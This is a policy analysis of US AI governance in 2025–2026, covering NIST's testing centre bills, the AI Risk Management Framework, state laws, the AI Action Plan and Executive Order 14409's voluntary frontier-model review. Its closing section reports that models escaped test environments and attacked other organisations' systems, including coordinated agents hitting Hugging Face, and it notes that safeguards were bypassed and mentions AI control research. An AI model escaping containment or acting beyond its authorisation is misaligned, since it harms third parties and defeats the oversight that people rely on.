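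Later texts contain less safety language. The long title of Obernolte's 2024 bill gave the centre the aim of American leadership in evaluating the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft of 16 June, has almost the same long title but omits those three qualities. The draft required the centre to publish the standards and guidelines it helped to develop. The final committee text, a substitute dated six days later, dropped that requirement. It also replaced "covered frontier systems" with AI systems that have "national or economic security implications", and gave the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency a part in defining them.

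The rules on information would limit what anyone outside the centre could do with its tests. The House Science Committee text would make publishing evaluations optional. Information a company provides could become public only with its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. A developer could therefore hand over evidence of a dangerous ability without giving any regulator grounds to act on it. Companies may well not cooperate with voluntary testing without such protections. Lieu's bill would similarly bar regulatory use, and S. 3952 would let only the company and the centre see material the company marks as confidential.

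Lieu's bill has by far the most safety language. "Reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" recurs throughout its section on the centre, and its definition of adversarial testing covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse. It would also require the centre to support research on "demonstrable safety risks". The title of the act and the name it gives the centre would suit a Trump administration press release. Advocates of the competitiveness frame have this kind of bill in mind, one that is presented as a leadership measure but contains safety provisions. However, the bill provides only that the centre "may" carry out the evaluations and measurement research it lists, and it authorises money for only one year. H.R. 9363 makes the centre's duties compulsory and authorises twelve times as much money in total.

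The 17 functions in S. 3952 are less closely related. They don't mention safety by name, but they bring back the authentication of AI-generated content, which the 2025 mandate had left out. They also include safeguards against the use of AI to develop weapons and a list of high-priority occupations for training. The Senate bill would set up a seven-year testing programme run jointly by NIST and the Energy Department. The programme would give priority to security weaknesses and dangers such as "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", use classified facilities where necessary, and offer developers voluntary tests of their general-purpose models. The bill also orders a report to identify federal regulations that hold back AI innovation and recommend ways to speed it up.

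None of the bills would let the centre block a release, make a company submit a model or fine anyone. The same was true of the bills in 2024, when the Senate version still had "safety" in its name, so the change of framing did not weaken the centre's proposed powers.

### The June 2026 committee vote

The House Science, Space and Technology Committee took up H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026 at a markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee voted unanimously to advance the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members disagreed over money, but not along party lines.

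Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" for the number of responsibilities it gave the centre. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, ten times the ceiling Congress had set for 2026, and then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed, and expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the floor. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work with the sponsors on the amount.

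Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on staffing, for similar reasons. The bill lets the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The limit of 15 doesn't apply to ordinary staff, but it matters because the centre competes for technical experts with AI companies that can pay far more. Obernolte wanted to remove the limit and again conceded that he didn't know the right number.

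The committee's other votes that day help to explain the unanimity. It approved several other AI bills, most without a vote against, and many concerned voluntary guidelines or programmes. One would set up a voluntary system for tracking flaws in AI, and another would support standards for identifying the origin of digital content. The committee also voted 29–0 to codify the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives academics access to computing power. The only open dispute was over a data centre bill. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered an amendment on how data centres affect nearby communities, and she did not offer it.

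So members agreed easily that the centre should exist, partly because the bill would not make companies do anything they disliked and the sponsors had put off the argument about money. The competitiveness frame doesn't explain all of this agreement, because the bill also appealed to security. Its new title replaced a word about standards with one about security, its tests concern weapons and hostile states, and the vote came weeks after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. The 2024 House bill had also reached this stage, under a different name, so the progress since then is in the funding offered. That has risen from $10 million for one year to $20 million a year for six, and an influential Republican is arguing for five times that.

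On 23 July Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed a separate bill with stronger duties, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), whose cosponsors include the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte defended it as a way to protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the country "the global leader in AI". Keeping the two bills apart protects the centre from a fight over regulation. But Obernolte and Trahan have also drafted a wider framework that would both write the centre into law and preempt many state AI laws. In that package the centre would gain support from firms that want preemption and lose support from members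 of Congress who oppose it.

### Status in December 2026

H.R. 9363 went no further in the months after the markup. Congress returned in September for a short session before the midterm elections, and members were then due to be away until mid-November (Shutt, 2026, *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the break until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

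A bill that can't get floor time may still become law as part of a larger one. Congress often uses the annual defence authorisation act for this because it passes one every year. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which both House bills would amend, became law that way. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators could add the centre to the final text, but it isn't clear that anyone has proposed this.

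If the bills are not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Babin will lose his chairmanship. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democratic chairs may prefer Lieu's wording on safety to Obernolte's on security, but Trump would still have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

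Divided government may also make writing the centre into law less urgent for a while, since Lewis found that agencies are less likely to end under it. The next serious threat to the centre is therefore likely to come in January 2029, when a new president takes office. If Congress passed a bill with a five-year sunset in 2027, the law would still be in force then but would expire before that president's term ended.

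## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework across three administrations

The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems, has a basis in statute, unlike the agency's testing centre. The Information Technology Laboratory, a different part of NIST from the testing centre, maintains the framework. Congress ordered it at the end of Trump's first term, NIST published it under Biden, and NIST is now revising it on the instructions of Trump's second administration.

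Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence authorisation act, which became law on 1 January 2021 when Congress overrode Trump's veto. His objections were unrelated to AI. The provision, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI and a duty to update it periodically. NIST must define the aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, security, robustness, privacy, fairness and bias, and incorporate industry best practices. It may not require anyone to use particular products. Congress authorised money for NIST's AI work under this section only until 2025, rising from $64 million in 2021 to $93.7 million, but the duty to update the framework has no end date.

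NIST released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The framework also reflects the principles in Trump's 2020 order on federal use of AI, as NIST explains in *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. An appendix lists NIST's aims for the framework, the first of which is to be "risk-based, resource-efficient, pro-innovation, and voluntary". The document therefore combined safety with the language of competitiveness two years before that framing became dominant in Washington.

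### The four functions, applied to a bank

The framework sorts risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists 72 outcomes under them. Firms may choose the outcomes that suit them. A bank, for instance, could apply the four functions to a machine learning model it wants to use for deciding which loan applicants to accept.

1. **Govern.** The bank makes its senior executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, adds the model to an inventory of its AI systems, and sets rules for checking software from outside suppliers.
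2. **Map.** Staff write down what the model is for, whom it will affect, which decisions a person will review, and what could go wrong, such as the rejection of sound applicants from one ethnic group. The bank also sets its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept. It decides not to use the model if any group's approval rate falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate.
3. **Measure.** Experts who did not build the model test its accuracy and security and check whether the bank can explain a rejection to the applicant. They find that the model approves 60 per cent of one group and 42 per cent of another. The second rate is 70 per cent of the first, so the model fails the bank's own test.
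4. **Manage.** The bank decides whether to retrain the model, restrict it or drop it. If the bank later puts the model to use, it monitors the results, lets applicants appeal, keeps a way to switch the model off, and tells the people affected about errors.

Banks already do much of what the framework recommends. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a consultancy's handbook, matches the framework's explainability principle to the notices that lenders send rejected applicants, and its fairness principle to fair-lending tests. The guide also notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule.

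The bank chose the 80 per cent limit because NIST does not prescribe risk tolerance. Another bank could choose 60 per cent, launch the same model, and follow the framework just as faithfully. Fair-lending law would restrain that bank, and NIST tells organisations to follow legal limits where they exist, but many newer uses of AI have no such limits.

### What the framework asks about severe harm

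Where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. A firm that followed this advice might stop work on a dangerous model before any government tester saw it. NIST also gives top priority to risks of serious injury or death, and recommends that systems fail safely and that staff be able to shut them down.

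Organisations using the framework must judge for themselves whether a risk is catastrophic, and NIST offers no threshold or test. A frontier developer, for example, would have to decide how much help to a would-be weapon maker is too much. NIST concedes that where people have not worked out how to set risk tolerances, such a framework may not be ready for use. That was probably the case for the most capable models in 2023.

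The generative AI profile, a companion document published in July 2024, covers these dangers in more detail. A profile adapts the framework to one technology or sector, and this one addresses the risk that generative AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The instruction to revise it

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The online edition's *Executive Summary* now carries a notice about this instruction. The plan did not ask NIST to withdraw the framework or cut the passage on catastrophic risk.

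The deletions would change the 2023 document less than one would expect from the instruction. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in its main text. The closest it comes to climate is one outcome on the environmental impact of training and running models. Diversity is more prominent, with one of the framework's 19 categories covering the prioritisation of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in an organisation's workforce, and other passages recommending diverse teams. Misinformation does appear in the generative AI profile, which has a section on information integrity.

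Fairness and bias would be harder to remove. The bank's comparison of approval rates falls under a separate outcome that the Action Plan did not mention, and the statute requires NIST to define both terms. An administration that wanted to remove them would have to ignore the law or persuade Congress to change it. Here the statute protects safety content as well as an organisation, although NIST could satisfy the wording with little more than a short definition.

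By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan, NIST had not published a revised framework, so the 2023 text remains current, including its category on diversity. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028 in any case. It has continued work on companion documents, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile to guide operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The "super intelligence" order has not changed the framework's title either. At the end of September, NIST still listed it under its old name on the renamed topic page.

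### How a voluntary standard gains force

No federal law makes a company follow the framework, but buyers, courts and state legislatures can attach consequences to it.

One way to get companies to follow a standard is through federal procurement. If Congress or the president tells agencies to use the standard, they can write it into their contracts, and companies that want government business then have to meet it. Congress has not done this for the AI framework. In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would do so, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A similar bill he sponsored in the previous Congress did not pass.

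Private contracts can have the same effect. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can require the supplier by contract to follow the framework, and can sue if it doesn't. An insurer can ask whether a company follows the framework before setting its premium. Contracts and underwriting decisions are mostly private, so it is hard to tell how common either practice is.

Courts can use the framework without any new legislation. In a negligence case, an industry standard is evidence of the reasonable care a defendant should have taken. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc adds that courts may also consult standards when deciding whether a product was defective or, before awarding punitive damages, whether a company acted in good faith. Compliance does not fully protect a company from liability. Fryc cites a case in which the manufacturer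 followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn anyone.

He also claims that courts are already using frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care for AI. The precedents he cites for this involve a school district and a cruise line, so the claim is better read as a forecast. The forecast is plausible because the legal reasoning does not depend on the product.

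### Texas and Colorado

State legislatures can write the framework into law, and Texas and Colorado did so in opposite ways.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a fairly short list of deliberate misuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. It also gives a defence to companies that can prove they complied with NIST's framework or another nationally or internationally recognised one. The act refers to the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, so a federal rewrite of the profile would also change what a company has to prove in a Texas court. A company that disliked the new text could rely on another recognised framework, such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

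Colorado gave NIST's framework more legal force than any other state did. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that influence decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Businesses that used these systems had to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. They could use such a programme as proof of reasonable care, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and compliance also gave them a defence against the state attorney general.

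The duty ended before it had any practical effect. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act, and soon formed a working group to revise it. Attempts to amend it failed in both the regular and special sessions of 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed.

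Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It does not mention NIST or offer a defence for following any framework. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy advocacy group, lists what the legislature took out:

- the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination;
- risk management programmes;
- impact assessments;
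- reports to the attorney general.

Companies will instead have to tell people when automated technology is influencing an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's part in it within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A Colorado bank will have to explain a rejection but will not have to run the fairness test that might have prevented it, unless another law requires one.

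The replacement applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a new motion from xAI could delay it, but in July The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still gave the January date.

Colorado repealed its AI law without a change in party control. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature in 2024 and in 2026, and the new law passed with large majorities. Pressure from industry, the lawsuit and the governor's own doubts were enough to bring about the repeal. The repeal did not affect NIST's document.

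Other states have mostly asked for less than Colorado did. Montana requires a risk management framework written with outside standards in mind, but only for AI in critical infrastructure. California and New York make developers of frontier models disclose how they use such standards. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would follow Texas and protect companies that meet certain standards from product liability suits. But a New York bill, S 1169, is closer to the Colorado model and would make companies adopt a risk policy that conforms to NIST's framework or to another standard the state attorney general chooses.

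### Evidence on use and the influence of industry

AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023) reported that Andrew Burt, founder of a law firm specialising in AI, thought the newly published framework had a very good chance of defining the standard legal approach to AI risk. The state laws support his prediction to some extent. There are also signs of interest abroad and in other parts of government. In January 2025 the page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) offered Japanese and Arabic translations and linked to a State Department guide on AI and human rights based on the framework.

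The evidence that the framework has changed what companies do is much weaker. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the software company Moveworks, told a House committee that NIST's standards were "actually pretty good" and contained many recommendations that his company followed, according to News From The States. But Moveworks may have been doing most of those things already. A study could provide better evidence by comparing companies that adopted the framework with similar ones that did not, and counting the tests they ran or the systems they withdrew. In 2023, NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, and no such study seems to have appeared.

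Critics of voluntary standards also object that industry writes them. For the AI framework, this objection has some basis in the statute, which requires NIST to include industry best practices. Companies can therefore help write the text by which a court may later judge them. But NIST published the comments it received, many contributors came from outside industry, and most companies would not have volunteered the framework's advice to stop developing dangerous systems.

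The criticism is more convincing about what the framework leaves out. The framework sets no limits on risk, and it lets a company's own staff assess a system as long as they were not its front-line developers. Both choices suit companies, though they might have appeared anyway in a guide written for every sector. They matter more under a law like the one in Texas, because the state gives up a claim against a company that has complied with the framework, even though the company picks its own limits.

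### The Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent

NIST has an older voluntary framework, for cybersecurity, which has been through more changes of government.

| | Cybersecurity Framework | AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by | President Obama, by executive order, February 2013 | Congress, by statute, January 2021 |
| First version | February 2014 | January 2023 |
| Backed by statute | December 2014 | From the start |
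| Compulsory for federal agencies | Since May 2017, by Trump's executive order | No |
| Later versions | 2018 and 2024 | None; revision in progress |

Like Executive Order 14110, the Cybersecurity Framework began as a Democratic president's decision. Congress supported it within two years, in a statute that calls for "industry-led" standards, and Trump then required federal agencies to use it. The 2024 version, released under Biden, added a "govern" function like the one in the AI framework and extended the intended audience beyond critical infrastructure. NIST still builds on it under Trump. In October 2026 the agency published a draft that reorganises its 2006 security handbook around the Cybersecurity Framework (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes another draft, which applies the framework's six functions to many kinds of technology risk, now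 including "super intelligence".

People often attribute the long life of such standards to their being voluntary. The generative AI profile supports that explanation. NIST wrote it under Biden's 2023 order, and the statute does not mention it, yet NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still offered it in June 2026, 17 months after Trump revoked the order. Colorado and Texas also fit the explanation. The framework lost its legal role in Colorado, which had made it a duty, but kept it in Texas, where it is optional.

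The Cybersecurity Framework is evidence against the simple form of this explanation. It has been compulsory for federal agencies since 2017 and has lasted through two further changes of president. But that obligation falls on the government, whereas Colorado's fell on businesses. Rules for agencies also survived the end of Biden's order, while rules for businesses did not. A standard seems to be at risk when it burdens companies that can lobby and sue. The Cybersecurity Framework may also have lasted because cybersecurity is framed as a security issue and has long had support from both parties.

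Voluntary standards are also hard to evaluate because organisations don't have to report whether they use them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed adoption of the Cybersecurity Framework in 2022, eight years after the first version. It found that the responsible agencies had determined how widely organisations used the framework in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

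## America's AI Action Plan and the 2026 order on frontier models

The White House published America's AI Action Plan, a strategy mainly about growth and exports, on 23 July 2025. The instruction to revise NIST's risk framework was one item in it. The plan's introduction describes a race for global dominance and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, reprints the introduction with comments from CNAS researchers.

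The recommendations fall under three headings. Under innovation, agencies look for regulations to repeal and consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. Under infrastructure, they speed up the building of data centres, chip factories and power lines. Under diplomacy and security, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose export packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, and other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, help arrange the deals. The plan justifies this export strategy on the grounds that countries unable to buy American systems would turn to America's rivals (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies). A country that buys such a package also takes on American standards. The deals must meet American security requirements, which the plan does not specify.

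### Safety content in a growth plan

Four groups of recommendations deal with serious harm.

| Subject | Main recommendation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, in partnership with their developers | Risks in American models are a preview of what adversaries will have |
| Interpretability and control | A research programme led by DARPA | Unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake |
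| Biosecurity | Compulsory screening of DNA orders at institutions with federal research funding | AI could help malicious people to make pathogens |
| Incident response | AI in the standards, playbooks and toolkits of response teams | AI failures should do little damage to critical services |

Most of these reasons belong to the security frame, including the one for interpretability research. The plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain a particular output, and it supports research to fix this so that the government can use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. The plan does not limit the release of any model or give AI developers a safety duty.

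Commentators disagreed on whether the research item was a serious commitment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treated it as central to the plan, whereas *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, listed interpretability among the gaps that might need more federal involvement. Either view was reasonable in July 2025, because the plan identified the problem clearly but set no budget for the programme.

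The biosecurity item is the only one of the four that would compel anyone outside government. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and screening means comparing each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. A customer can evade screening by splitting a dangerous sequence into fragments and ordering them from different suppliers, so the plan also proposed a way for suppliers to share data.

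The screening requirement had already lasted through one change of government. Biden's Executive Order 14110 made screening a condition of federal research funding, and Trump renewed the condition in an order on biological research after revoking Biden's order (Hopkins, 2025, *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*). An updated screening framework was due on 1 August 2025.

### The audit of August 2026

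The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) looked for public evidence of progress on each of the plan's 103 recommendations. As of 27 August 2026, the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public sources. "Completed" means only that an agency had produced a public output, such as a document, not that the output had any effect. Some of the unverifiable work may be finished but classified, so the audit probably understates progress on the security items.

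Evaluation did comparatively well. The NIST centre had published several reports on Chinese models, but the auditors found no public evidence that agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

Progress on biosecurity was poor. More than a year after the updated framework was due, the auditors found neither a government-wide replacement with the enforcement the plan called for nor a scheme for suppliers to share data. The 2024 framework still applies to federally funded life sciences research, but it relies on suppliers to attest that they screen.

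The research programme now exists as AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed with the NIST centre. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) cites the plan's recommendation and draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies. One of the programme's three strands is AI control, which NSF describes as groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The NIST centre's own mandate leaves out this loss-of-control problem. On its *AI Forge* page, DARPA justifies funding such research by saying it could speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. In August 2026 the AI Forge website reported 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes.

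The NIST centre's autumn 2026 guidance on incident response covers incidents during training and evaluation. The plan focused mainly on failures in critical services, which happen after release.

The plan's economic items had similar trouble. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for the export programme but had not publicly named any package, and the auditors found no financing commitment for one. Agencies had chosen sites for data centres but had not completed any of the centres. The Wilson Center concluded that progress was greatest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. That explains the safety items' record better than their framing does, because an evaluation report is a document, whereas DNA screening requires enforcement. The Wilson Center wants Congress to provide durable authority and funding, and to require regular public reports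 on all 103 recommendations.

### Models with strong cyber abilities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that only the very best human experts could still outdo it at discovering software flaws and turning them into attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). By May it had limited the release because it considered the model too powerful for the general public. Its leaders had reportedly told the White House in March that the model was an "unstoppable weapon". Banks and others grew worried, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), and pressure grew for the government to vet the most powerful systems.

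Banks can use a model like this to find and repair flaws in their software, but criminals can use it to find the same flaws and break in. If banks, hospitals and power companies get the model a few weeks before everyone else, they can make some of the repairs first. Officials built their response around this head start.

The Action Plan anticipated that AI would become more useful to both attackers and defenders. Besides evaluations, it proposed a centre for sharing intelligence on AI security threats across critical infrastructure, and guidance for companies on AI-specific flaws. It did not propose giving defenders early access to new models. By July, Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, thought the plan's emphasis on national security prescient. But they reported that the White House had departed from the plan in handling security vulnerabilities,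 and that this had added to market uncertainty.

### The signing that Trump called off

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating an executive order. The draft allowed developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that at least Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May 2026 with technology executives present.

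Trump called off the signing of the order hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers" wanted. Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the three had persuaded the White House to call off the signing, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for this, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of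 AI executive order* (2026) gave another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It was largely the same as the earlier draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, except that the government's preview was cut from 90 days to 30. The cut may be smaller than it looks, because reports described the 90 days as time before a model's release, whereas the 30 days end when selected partners receive the model, which could be some time before the public does.

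### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Much of the order concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a procedure. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes these steps:

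1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's cyber abilities, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model above the line becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer during this period.
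4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The fifth step follows from a clause at the end of the section that rules out reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order doesn't specify what should happen if officials find a serious danger during the 30 days. They can warn the developer and prepare defences, but nothing in section 3 lets them delay the release.

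NIST has a small part in the order. The three lead agencies consult it, through the Commerce Department, when they design the benchmarks and the framework, but the order does not name it among the bodies that advise the NSA director on whether a particular model is covered. Yet NIST's testing centre already had agreements with five developers and had tested models for cyber abilities since 2024. One industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in the subject, since CISA and NIST usually lead such work.

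The order is also narrow. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that deceived its developers, would not become a covered model unless it also had strong cyber abilities. Biden's order had covered both dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, treats the new order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. It points to gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order depends on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 created.

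The government still used compulsion elsewhere, despite the voluntary design. In June, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the safeguards on its new model, the administration imposed a temporary export control that restricted access for non-Americans. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. The clause against licensing applies only to section 3, so it does not limit export controls, as a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model in July 2026 would have known.

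### Security brought testing back, competitiveness limited it

NIST never stopped testing AI models before release, but no presidential order backed that work between January 2025 and June 2026. Security arguments about hackers, banks and hostile states persuaded the White House to issue a new order, which gives the main decisions to a military intelligence agency. Trump had framed AI policy around dominance since his first week back in office, but that framing had not produced such an order in sixteen months.

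The competitiveness frame accounts for most of the limits. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for postponing the signing, and the review window was shorter when he returned to the order. His officials then presented the ban on compulsory licensing as proof that they would not burden innovators. The evidence on motives comes largely from anonymous sources, and there were other objections to the 90-day review. Companies wondered, for example, whether it would stop them from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Still, the sequence shows that the two frames pushed the same text in opposite directions within a fortnight.

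Neither frame has given the order much legal protection. It is an executive order, so the next president can revoke it, as happened to Biden's. It has not yet been through a change of president.

### The unpublished framework and its critics

On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the finished framework. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Officials want models that are nearly ready for launch, and will hold them in high-security environments that log all access.

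A company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review, which goes further than the order. Developers often use their best models internally for months before release, and many earlier proposals for AI rules did not address this. If the report is right, this security measure would also reduce the risk of accidents, because an unreleased model can do damage inside the company that built it.

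The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model once it is released, so an early preview would be the government's last chance to prepare. The omission also includes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them. Smaller American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

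Critics came from both left and right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted oversight in a civilian agency where people could question it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking for the framework to be published. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but argued that Congress could not write good law on frontier AI without seeing the standards, and that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour those companies.

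In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises a second objection, that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they have the security clearances and take no money from the developers. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, since a power company cannot currently find out whether it qualifies. The extra check would use up some of a 30-day window, but Liu considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon.

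The administration argues that partnership gets more done than regulation. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work alongside industry, and denies that the government is picking winners and losers. It dates from June, before the complaint about secrecy, so it does not answer it. There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmarks. If they were public, developers could train a model to stay below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities officials fear most. The case for classifying the definition of a covered model or the criteria for partners is much weaker.

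### The White House Accord

Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments, or reached the internet from them, and broke into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests, for which it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. No hostile state or criminal had directed the models, so these were accidents, which the safety frame covers. A benchmark of cyber ability can show that a model is able to do such things, but not whether it will do them unprompted.

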